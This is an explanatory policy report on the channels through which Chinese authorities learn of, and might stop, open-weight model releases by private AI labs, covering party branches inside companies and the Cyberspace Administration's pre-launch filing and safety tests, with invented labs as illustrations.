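# What Beijing learns before a private Chinese AI lab releases a model

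## What advance notice and pre-release review mean for an open-weight model

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, and several of them publish models for anyone to download. The Chinese party-state has many ways of keeping up with these companies. Party members work inside them, ministries call them in for talks, state funds buy shares, and regulators collect filings. It is a separate question how much officials learn this way about a particular finished model before its release, and whether they could still do anything about it. The question is pressing because publishing a model takes little more than uploading a set of files, which a lab can do within hours of deciding to.

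### Weights, and why a release is final

Training a language model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, as Krywko explained in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026), so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the company that trained it. In an open-weight release, the company posts the weights for download. Chinese companies and officials usually call this "open source", somewhat loosely, since most developers keep their training data and training code private. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI models, the phrase mostly means open weights.

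The alternative is a hosted service. The company keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Every request passes through the company, which can watch for abuse, change the model at any time, block users or shut the service down.

For an open-weight model, the date to watch is the day the weights are published, which may not be the day the model launches. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. Three days after the launch, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. It could limit access this way because the model was not available elsewhere. On 27 July it published the weights, allowing developers anywhere to download, run and adapt Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global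 AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Had an official objected on 20 July, Moonshot could have closed the service and withheld the weights, but by 28 July it could only have closed the service.

Once released, weights can be withdrawn only in a limited way. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, treats this as a real obstacle for casual users. Deletion does little to stop a determined user, who can find a copy that somebody else has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can fix it for everybody at once, but people running their own copies of an open-weight model may never install the fix.

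Safeguards are also weaker after release. Users can retrain a downloaded model on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Some protections are separate filters that run on the company's servers, so they aren't included in the download. DeepSeek acknowledges in a December 2026 risk policy that the guardrails on its service do not come with the weights, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (刘, 2026), a report in the business outlet Yicai. An official who tests the hosted version is therefore testing a better-protected product than the one people will download.

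Not every open release is dangerous. Openness lets outside researchers inspect a model, lets hospitals and banks run one without sending data abroad, and gives poorer countries a model they could not afford to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may well outweigh the risks for models too weak to do much harm. But early information matters more when a release is final. Learning about a problem a day after a hosted launch is awkward, while learning about it a day after the weights are out is mostly too late, for other countries as well as China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

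### The companies

Six companies matter most here. "Private" means that the state does not run them, though it may own shares in them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles four of the six and is the source of most of the details below.

- **DeepSeek** is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It publishes its weights, including those of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025.
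- **Moonshot AI** counts Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. It publishes the weights of its Kimi models, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026.
- **Zhipu**, now known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and has raised money from state entities as well as technology companies. It publishes its GLM models; the weights of the latest, GLM-5.3, were public by late October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).
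- **MiniMax** is a startup that makes video as well as language models. It publishes weights, and in October 2026 a social media account tied to the state broadcaster named it alongside DeepSeek as having registered to release models openly, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).
- **Alibaba's Qwen team** sits inside the cloud business of a company listed on the stock market. It publishes models in many sizes, and in July 2026 it promised the weights of Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters.
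- **ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, is the least clear case. Meinhardt and colleagues list it among the large companies pursuing open models, but a new ByteDance model does not reliably come with weights.

The licences have grown looser. DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT License, which permits almost anything. Alibaba also loosened its terms between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A company has no technical means of controlling what people do with their copies, and a permissive licence also leaves it little legal ground to object.

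Chinese labs have a commercial reason to publish their weights. US export controls limit the chips they can buy, and a lab short of chips cannot serve users worldwide from its own servers. If it publishes the weights, other companies will host the model on theirs. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that this works "like an amplifying effect". An official who wants to delay a release is asking the company to forgo that wider distribution for as long as the delay lasts.

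Releases also come in quick succession. On Friday, 31 July 2026, DeepSeek opened a public test of its V4-Flash model to developers, while MiniMax and ByteDance launched the video models H3 and Seedance 2.5, according to Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*. DeepSeek also said the official version of V4-Pro would be "coming soon", but gave no date. Anyone in government trying to follow unreleased models would have had three companies to ask about that week.

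### The authorities

"Beijing" is shorthand for a number of bodies that want different things. The party centre, meaning Xi Jinping and the leadership organs of the Communist Party, is at the top and sets the general line. Cautious officials and ambitious companies can both quote Xi on AI to support their positions. He told a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

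The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns the line into plans and oversees the ministries. Four agencies below it have a direct interest in AI models. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes how their standing has risen and fallen:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology took the lead after the national AI plan of 2017, when the aim was to catch up and regulation was light.
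- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) overtook it from 2020. The CAC began as a manager of online content and expanded into data and algorithms, and its main worry about chatbots has been what they tell Chinese users about politics.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, gained ground once the economy weakened in 2022. It signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, right behind the CAC, and signing order is one measure of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. Its job is largely to ask what a rule will cost in growth.
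- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports, which brings it into the picture when a model leaves the country.

Provincial governments are closest to the companies. They compete to attract AI firms and support them with subsidies and public investment, so they have good reason to know which ones are doing well. They also have a stake in the success of the leading local company, which makes them unlikely to delay its next model.

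The Carnegie history calls the relations between these agencies fiercely competitive, so what one office learns may not soon reach the others. A provincial official in Hangzhou may hear about a model weeks before anyone at the CAC does, and may have no particular reason to pass it on.

### Four things that often get merged

There are several steps between the government being close to a Chinese AI company and the government approving that company's model, but news coverage tends to skip them.

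**Familiarity** is general knowledge of a firm: who runs it, who owns it, how many chips it has, and whether its founder is reliable. Officials can have a great deal of it. According to press reports that the Carnegie history cites, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. This is close supervision, but officials could do all of it without learning what the next model can do or when it will come out. These measures also came after the success of R1, which seems to have surprised China's leaders.

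**Advance notice** is information about a coming release that reaches officials before the weights are public. Officials may learn little from it. When Moonshot announced in July that Kimi K3's weights would follow by the 27th, officials and the public had up to ten days' notice. This notice was fairly informative because they could also use the hosted model in the meantime. When a lab launches its service and publishes its weights on the same day, outsiders don't learn the date or get to try the model beforehand.

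**Registration** officially records a planned act. Since 16 October 2026, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies to register certain technology exports in advance, stating mainly who is sending what to whom, for what use and at what expected value. The CAC's filing for public AI services is a related procedure, but it applies to a service offered in China, not to a set of weights. A record of a plan can help an official who wants to ask more questions, but it does not require anyone to have run the model.

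**Pre-release review** is an official examination that determines whether a company may release a model. A review by the company's own safety committee does not count, however strict, because the committee's members are not officials. The term also excludes ministry tests if the company can release the model whatever the result, and bans that officials impose without examining the model.

A serious review of an open-weight model would take a lot of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers run the usual tests for closed models plus additional ones, since bad actors can retrain an open-weight model to remove its protections. The reviewer would also need a standard for blocking a release. One candidate is marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to the danger from models and other technologies already available. However, a series of releases, each only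 slightly riskier than the one before, can pass this test every time and still add up to a large increase in risk. In China, where several labs publish strong models within weeks of each other, each lab can justify its release by pointing to the previous one.

### Five questions for any channel

For any channel between a lab and the state, five questions separate these cases:

1. When does the information arrive?
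2. What does it contain?
3. Must the firm give it?
4. Who receives it?
5. Can that recipient stop the release?

Heron is an invented private lab in a provincial capital. It has a Party branch, a state fund among its shareholders and a popular chatbot that has completed its CAC filing. Provincial officials toured the office in March and left with a slide deck. On a Monday in September, Heron's engineers finish a new model, Heron 4, and decide to publish the weights on Thursday. On Tuesday the founder runs into an acquaintance from the provincial science office and mentions that something big is coming that week.

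| | The tour in March | The remark on Tuesday | A pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | Six months before release | Two days before | Early enough to run tests |
| What? | Staff, chips, revenue, general plans | That a model is coming this week | The weights, and test results with safeguards removed |
| Must the firm give it? | No, though refusing would be unwise | No | Yes |
| Who receives it? | Officials who promote local industry | One acquaintance | A body able to test models |
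| Can they stop the release? | There is no finished model to stop | Only by finding someone senior, fast | Yes |

By Wednesday night the state knows a great deal about Heron, including the founder's university, the largest shareholders and the secretary of the Party branch. It has only one sentence about Heron 4, which one official remembers and may not have thought worth repeating.

A fair objection to the last row is that Chinese officials do not always need a specific legal power to make a company wait. A phone call from the right office would probably be enough to keep Heron 4 off the internet. The state has stopped bigger launches, such as the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group, which it suspended at the last minute in November 2020. But a stock market debut has a prospectus and a published date, so everyone who might want to stop it knows when to act. Regulators opened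 their investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi just after its shares had begun trading in New York in 2021, and Didi left the exchange the following year. Published weights have no equivalent of delisting, so informal power helps only if someone who holds it hears about the model before Thursday and learns enough to want to stop the release.

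## Communist Party organisations inside AI companies

A party organisation is a branch or committee of Communist Party members who work in the same company. No ministry has staff inside a private lab every day, but the party may well have members there, and some of them may be training the next model. If officials get early word of a release from inside a company, the party organisation is the obvious route. Whether officials learn of releases this way depends on what members have to report and to whom.

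### What the law requires

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, applies to both private and state-owned companies. It calls for a party organisation in each company, in line with the party's constitution, and requires the company to provide "necessary conditions" for its activities. It does not give the party organisation a board seat, a vote or a right to see documents. By contrast, Article 17 requires a company to ask its trade union's opinion before deciding on a restructuring, a bankruptcy filing or another major issue in its operations.

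Article 30 of the party constitution requires a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full party members (English text in China Daily, 2023). The Chinese Communist Party's *中国共产党支部工作条例（试行）*, trial rules for party branches, repeats this threshold and makes the branch responsible for educating, managing and supervising its members. *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Ma, 2024) lists three types of organisation by size: a branch for three to 50 members, a general branch for 50 to 100, and a committee for more than 100.

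Article 33 of the Chinese Communist Party's constitution gives party organisations different roles in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee leads, sets the direction, and discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the party organisation carries out party policy, guides and supervises the company's compliance with the law, leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League, looks after the lawful interests of all sides, and promotes the company's "healthy development". The article's Chinese text gives it no decision-making power.

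The Company Law makes the same distinction. Article 170 gives the party organisation a leading role in "state-invested" companies, where it studies and discusses significant matters of operation and management. Zeng (2026) writes in *From Party Policy to Law* that this was the first time company law had formally given party branches such authority. The practice is older, and *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, which uses official documents and interviews with managers, officials and academics, found that the party had consolidated its dominance over decisions and appointments in state-owned enterprises.

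Article 168 limits this stricter regime to companies that the state wholly owns or controls. A lab still counts as private if it sells a few percent to a state fund, or if the state holds a golden share, a small stake with special rights. Managers at a state-owned lab would therefore routinely take a model release to the party committee if they considered it major, while a private lab can decide on a release without telling its party branch.

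### How common they are

Party organisations used to be rare in private firms. Ma reports that at the end of 1999 the Organisation Department, which handles the party's personnel, found them in 1.5 percent of China's private companies. By 2017 the share had reached 73 percent. Among the 500 largest private companies, it was 92 percent in 2020, according to the Chinese Private Enterprise Survey.

Ma made a separate count for internet companies, using the top 100 firms in a 2020 ranking by an industry association and a centre under the industry ministry. Only 18 of the 100 mentioned party building on their own websites, so Ma searched party and news sites for the rest. Of the 89 private firms in the ranking, 76 (85 percent) had a party organisation. All the top 30 firms had one. Three quarters of the 76 had set up their first in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping took power.

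The 85 percent figure is probably a minimum, because Ma found no public information on the other 13 firms, and they may still have had party members. Most of the 13 sold services such as data centres and recruitment to other businesses. Firms that published content, even small ones, nearly always had a party organisation. Dependence on the Chinese market also seemed to matter. Kunlun Tech, a games company that earned 70 percent of its revenue abroad, was among the 13.

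An AI lab's chatbot constantly produces content for Chinese users, which should attract the party's attention. But a lab that wants foreign developers to build on its model weights has a reason to keep its party work quiet. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (2025) found that the tension between party influence and global business norms is sharper for companies expanding abroad.

Party organisations can also be very small even where coverage is high. In Dezhou, a city in Shandong province, six party members from five internet companies formed a joint branch in 2020. Each company had a party organisation on paper, with about one person in it.

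### What they do

Much of a party branch's work consists of holding study sessions on leaders' speeches, recruiting members, and recommending members for management and technical jobs. Branches also help founders get seats on the consultative bodies where business people meet officials. In early 2020 the party committee for Shenzhen's internet sector put forward 17 private entrepreneurs for such seats, according to Ma. In return, companies with a party organisation can expect easier bank loans and someone to take their complaints to the local government.

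Ma states that party organisations have no decision-making power over a private firm's daily management. But they do give the party a way to monitor routine activities such as content moderation, the hiring of editors and corporate investment plans. Of these, investment plans are the closest to a release schedule. Party guidance from 2012 also suggests inviting the party secretary to a company's important meetings. A secretary who attends will hear about new products early, but the guidance is only a suggestion, so a company can choose not to invite the secretary.

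When researchers visited four private companies in Guangdong province in September 2023, they found very different arrangements:

- At CVTE, an electronics manufacturer, about 1,700 of 6,000 employees were party members. The party secretary was also the chief strategic resources officer, and most business units had their own branch.
- NetEase, a large internet company, had 1,331 members among 30,000 staff. Its party secretary was a vice president, but the director of public affairs said the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions.
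- Lion TCR, a small biotechnology company with headquarters in Singapore, set up a party committee because officials asked it to. Its chief executive described the committee's function as mainly symbolic.
- At Haoyuan, a family business that runs a resort, the party secretary was the director of arts and decorations.

None of the four had a board member on its party committee. These are the companies' own accounts of a sensitive subject, and a public affairs director at a New York-listed firm has good reason to play down the party's role. NetEase's record is more mixed than the director suggested. Around the time of two party congresses, its party committee guided a team that checked news and advertising for political problems and made more than 200 suggestions. Sina Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform, formed a party committee in 2015 under pressure from Beijing's party authorities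 and put party members into content moderation jobs.

Party organisations seem to have the most practical influence in companies whose product is public speech. A lab's party branch might well take an interest in how a chatbot answers questions about Xi Jinping or Taiwan, but it has much less obvious reason to ask whether the model's weights would help someone write malware.

### What is known about the AI companies

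Alibaba has one of the longest party histories of the six companies. Ma dates its first branch to 2000 and reports 3,300 members by 2018. The Qwen team very likely includes some of them, but the company-wide total does not show how many work on models. Johnson's essay for the Hoover Institution, *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (2023), describes complex party organisations inside Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group that investor materials rarely disclose. ByteDance has had a party committee since 2017, but Johnson finds its party structure hard to see from outside.

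MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not exist in 2020, and Zhipu was about a year old, so all four startups are too young for Ma's sample. The argument that they have party organisations rests on the three-member rule, and it is fairly strong. The party has about 100 million members, roughly one in 14 people in China, and it recruits at the universities where the labs find their engineers. A lab with 150 employees would very likely have at least three members.

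The rule does not guarantee a working branch. Ma explains that some companies above the threshold have none, because nobody suitable can serve as secretary or because employees have not transferred their membership from a previous workplace. Party authorities have seldom punished this, particularly at firms that had not caught their attention. DeepSeek has attracted much attention since January 2025, so it seems likely to have a branch. The rule does not indicate who would lead that branch or what it would report.

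### How a release date would have to travel

Suppose an engineer working on Heron 4 at Heron, the invented lab, belongs to the company's party branch and learns on Monday that the weights will be released on Thursday. The CAC in Beijing will hear about it through the party only if several people pass the news on, and any of them could keep it to themselves.

1. **The engineer.** Article 3 of the party constitution lists members' duties. They must study party theory, carry out party decisions, keep party and state secrets, be honest with the party, and pass on the public's opinions and demands. An employer's product plans are not on the list. The engineer has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement with Heron.
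2. **The branch secretary.** The secretary may well know already. In a 2021 official account that Ma quotes, senior managers served as party secretary in 76.7 percent of 722 important internet companies. Article 10 requires the branch to report on its work to the level above, but its main tasks under Article 32 are things like study, recruitment, supervising members and making sure that staff obey the law. A secretary who thought a release was illegal would have grounds to report it. A secretary who is also an executive has a commercial interest in a lawful release going ahead on time.
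3. **The local party committee.** Many cities and provinces have an Internet Sector Party Committee, which oversees party building in internet companies. The director of the local cyberspace administration also heads this committee. This is the best feature of the whole route, because a report from Heron's branch could reach the regulator's local office in one step. But the committee's business with Heron is party building, and the information it normally gets concerns employees' opinions and grievances.
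4. **The central agency.** Central party bodies do not deal with these committees directly, according to Ma. They work through their own local offices. Someone in the provincial capital would have to decide that Heron 4 was worth raising with Beijing, and do so by Wednesday.

A broader reporting duty might apply. Party rules in 共产党员网's *中共中央印发《中国共产党重大事项请示报告条例》* (2019) require party organisations to report major matters to the level above, and members to report them to their organisation. Article 3 defines major matters as those beyond the reporter's own authority, or those within it that affect the overall situation and have wide influence. An official could argue that a leading AI model qualifies, but the article's own examples are more political, such as carrying out central decisions, leading economic and social development, and the way members and leading officials perform their duties.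 A junior engineer would probably not think these cover a release date.

But Article 181 of the Company Law forbids directors, supervisors and senior executives to disclose a company's confidential information unlawfully. A Chinese company seems unlikely to sue its party secretary for reporting to the party, but the article gives a cautious secretary one more reason to wait until somebody asks.

The five questions show how much depends on ownership:

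| | Party committee in a state-owned company | Party branch in a private lab |
|---|---|---|
| When does the information arrive? | Before the decision, if the release counts as a major matter | When a member mentions it, if anyone does |
| What does it contain? | Management's proposal | Probably a name and a date |
| Must the firm give it? | Yes, for major matters | No |
| Who receives it? | The committee itself | The secretary, then perhaps local party officials |
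| Can that recipient stop the release? | Yes | Not formally, though a senior official who hears of it can put pressure on the founder |

Even the Party committee in a state-owned company does not amount to pre-release review, because it could block a model that no one had tested or approve one based on a sales forecast.

### ByteDance in 2018

ByteDance ran into serious trouble with regulators in April 2018, even though it had had a party committee for about a year. It owned Toutiao, a popular news app, and Neihan Duanzi, an app where users shared jokes and short videos, many of them crude. On 9 April, app stores removed Toutiao on official orders. The next day, China's broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi permanently because of vulgar content.

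ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology on 11 April. He wrote that the app's content had been out of step with core socialist values, and promised to expand the content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000. He also promised to strengthen party building, which suggests that the existing committee had not been doing what officials wanted.

The committee may have missed the problem, or noticed it and failed to persuade managers. It may also have warned officials, who then did nothing for months. Each possibility casts doubt on the idea that a party committee gives regulators reliable early warning. Officials also did not need a source inside ByteDance to find the material, because it was public, whereas an unreleased model is much harder to spot.

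Closing the app was at least simple, because it ran on ByteDance's own servers. The same order would do little about published weights.

The party has put more effort into internet companies since then, so the case may understate what a committee can do now. Later in 2018 the Organisation Department and the CAC held a national conference on party building in the sector, and the department issued guidelines in 2019. By 2021, 31 provinces and provincial-level cities had Internet Sector Party Committees, as did nearly 80 percent of prefectural cities, according to the account that Ma quotes. In 2023 a new party body, the Central Social Work Department, took over coordinating party building in private companies. These changes make it more likely that a lab has an active branch, but they added no explicit duty to report product plans.

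### Control or signalling

Some scholars think that legal details, such as what Article 18 says about party branches, matter little. Johnson argues that Chinese firms are "no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word". According to Johnson, the party exerts pressure mainly through its disciplinary body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corruption and political disloyalty. State security forces, cyber authorities and local governments add to that pressure. A founder who fears an investigation will answer questions about an unreleased model even if no rule requires it.

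*From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”* (Blanchette, 2020) describes party organisations in firms as one part of a wider expansion that includes state investment funds. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also supports this view, since it obliges organisations and citizens to assist with intelligence work.

Many members of the US Congress agree, and they pressed the point when TikTok's chief executive testified in March 2023. A year later Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The law treats a company headquartered in China as controlled by a foreign adversary, without requiring proof that a party official ever gave it an order.

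Alibaba does not fit well with the view that the party controls companies through their internal party organisations. It had been building its party organisation for two decades, and its founder, Jack Ma, was a party member. Ma nevertheless attacked China's financial regulators in a public speech in October 2020, shortly before they halted Ant's stock market debut. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba a record 18.228 billion yuan for monopolistic practices. If the party had been steering the company from inside, it would probably not have needed to punish Alibaba so publicly. Johnson could fairly reply that the punishments restored the party's authority and that founders have been more careful since. But that argument is about fear of the state, which does not depend on a company having a party branch.

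Legal scholars Lin and Milhaupt take the opposing view, that companies use party building mainly to signal loyalty. Their study, *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, examined how Chinese companies wrote the party into their charters. Later figures fit their view reasonably well. The share of private companies listed in mainland China that had amended their charters this way rose from 5 percent in 2018 to almost half by 2022. About 82 percent of those companies used standard wording based on the Company Law. A company can add two such sentences to its charter to please local officials without changing how it launches products.

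Ma's evidence on incentives also supports the signalling view, since loans, seats and access to officials are good reasons to set up a branch whether or not anyone in the company cares about party theory. The signalling view explains Weibo's moderators and NetEase's news checks less well, because party members there did real work on the product. The remaining 18 percent of charter amendments also gave the party more than the standard wording did.

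My own reading of the evidence would favour signalling for ordinary weeks and control for emergencies.

The journalist Richard McGregor, whom Ma cites, described one function of a private firm's party organisation as that of a "sleeper cell to be activated in a crisis". Article 16 of the party constitution supports that role by obliging lower party organisations to carry out decisions from above. An official who had already decided to delay Heron 4 could use the branch to make sure the company complied, but the branch would be much less help to one who had never heard of the model.

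## The Cyberspace Administration's filing of public AI services

A company must submit a chatbot to the CAC before opening it to the public in China. This makes filing a more dependable source of information than a party branch, which passes on news of a model only if somebody thinks to mention it. The company provides documents and test accounts, officials test the model, and the service stays closed until they are satisfied. This is the closest thing to pre-release review that China has had. But the requirement applies to offering a public service, so a lab can publish a model's weights without filing.

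### Who has to file

The CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC.

The phrase is vague, but officials seem to read it broadly. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers who guided AI companies through the process in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Typical chatbots and image generators all had to file, and some products meant only for businesses may have had to as well.

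According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch, but the final text limited this to services that might sway or mobilise the public. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that between the two versions, scholars published objections and companies such as Baidu quietly lobbied for changes.

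### From self-assessment to filing number

The Interim Measures do not describe any tests. They refer companies to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. The CAC still runs that older procedure, and Bit Wise's lawyers considered it largely a formality. For public chatbots it added a second, much harder one, which applies before launch. A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out how this works:

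1. The company contacts the provincial CAC and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and prepares test accounts.
3. Provincial officials review the papers and run safety tests on the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model, then submits again.
4. The provincial office passes the case to the central CAC, which reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical assessment.
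5. If the central CAC approves, the company receives a filing number. If not, it has to start the filing again.

An app that only calls a model somebody else has filed goes through a lighter procedure, without the security assessment report.

The process has been less orderly in practice. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded documents. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC used outside testing agencies. There is no official figure for how long the process takes. *CAC Filing System* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, puts the provincial and national reviews together at three to six months, which is best taken as a rough estimate.

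Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, has written that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan has argued that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide fits Sheehan's account better. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but it still cannot sell its chatbot until regulators accept the registration.

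For a new Chinese chatbot, the filing does well on all five questions. Before launch, the company must give the regulator information that includes access to the model itself, and the regulator can block the launch.

Singer and Sheehan count 64 services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By January 2026, Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models, about 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). That implies about 670 nationwide. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling with the volume, so officials may not look closely at each one.

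### What the tests measure

Companies assess themselves against a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction lists filing among its uses, and a company that ignored it would probably not get through filing. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it.

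The company has to build three sets of test questions and update them at least monthly:

| Questions | Minimum number | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| The model should refuse | 500 | 300 checked by hand | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model should answer | 500 | 300 checked by hand | Refuses at most 5% |

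The test in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Its questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, along with topics such as gender and health.

An answer counts as acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, promoting separatism, and spreading pornography or harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

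Officials' own tests are not public, but they seem to have the same emphasis. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the main focus. Singer and Sheehan describe specialised CAC teams auditing how often models responded appropriately to politically sensitive queries.

None of the 31 risks is the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. A company could put questions about malware or pathogens under "endangering national security", or under the catch-all heading for other content that the law prohibits, but a dangerous model could still pass. Suppose a company puts all such questions under the catch-all heading and includes only the minimum of 50. A model that answered every one helpfully would fail 2.5 percent of a 2,000-question bank, and the standard allows 10 percent. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions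 out of 500, or 4 percent, and the standard allows 5 percent. The model would pass both tests as long as the samples had the same mix as the full banks.

A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a chatbot insulting a region of China, but much less so when it is giving instructions for growing a pathogen, where a single good answer could be enough. Questions and answers are also a poor way to test whether an AI agent could break into a network given several hours. The standard's coverage of cybersecurity is mostly about attacks on the model, such as data theft and hidden backdoors.

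The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's output before any filter changes it. The Guangzhou guide likewise calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra moderation and one without. Officials can therefore try something close to what a person who downloads an open-weight model would get. They would still not learn how the model behaves after someone has retrained it to remove its safeguards, since the question tests don't require testing a retrained version.

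In the summer of 2026, as Chinese labs approached the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models, commentators debated whether the filing system could be extended to dangerous capabilities. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would have little to add to its existing framework. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Sheehan and the analyst Kevin Xu treated the CAC's ability to cover cyber risk through its content tests as an open question. Hogue-Spears has a point about the existing procedures, because companies already hand over test accounts and retrain models when officials object. But the CAC would need different tests and people able to run them. It would also need a new rule for when testing starts, or a lab could still publish a model's weights before the tests began.

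### Why publishing weights does not trigger a filing

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures cover the use of generative AI to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. According to *平衡与发展*, by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, drafters added this exclusion after public comments on the April draft, and it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model. The exclusion was meant to help research and internal use. The freedom it leaves for releasing open weights looks more like a side effect.

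The definitions in Article 22 support this reading. "Generative AI technology" means models and related techniques, while a "provider" is someone who uses that technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface. Model weights on a hosting site are technology in this sense, and they generate nothing until somebody runs them.

Egret is another invented lab. Unlike Heron, it has no public product in China and has never filed anything with the CAC. On a Monday it uploads the weights of its first model to a foreign hosting site.

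| When | What happens | Does anyone have to file? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Egret uploads the weights | No. Egret has published a model but offers no service |
| Wednesday | A US cloud company sells access to the model to American customers | No. The users are outside China |
| Friday | A hospital in Wuhan downloads the model for its own staff | No. This is internal use |
| A month later | A startup in Chengdu wants to open a public chatbot that runs on the weights | Yes, the startup |
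| Two months later | Egret wants to open its own app in China | Yes, Egret |

Egret has to file because of its app. By the time the provincial testers first log in, the weights have been public for at least two months. If the testers dislike the model's answers about Taiwan, Egret can retrain it, submit the new version, and launch the Chinese app with that, but the hospital and the American cloud company will still have the old one. Where no other law sets a penalty, the strongest sanction in Article 21 is an order to suspend the service, and Egret was not yet running one on that Monday.

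The text makes it difficult to argue that Egret has offered something to the Chinese public just because people in China can download the weights. In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform where users could generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, with adapted versions of an open model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that the court held the platform responsible as a service provider because it had modified the model for particular uses, offered it directly to users and made money from the results. This was a copyright case, so it doesn't settle who must file, but it fits the general pattern of regulating whoever runs the service.

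When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights (Jamestown Foundation, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). The word "allowed" implies that somebody made a decision. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, similarly infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped it by legal or other means. This inference is reasonable for Kimi K3 only because Moonshot chose to open the hosted service before it published the weights, and it is weaker for a model whose weights appear on launch day.

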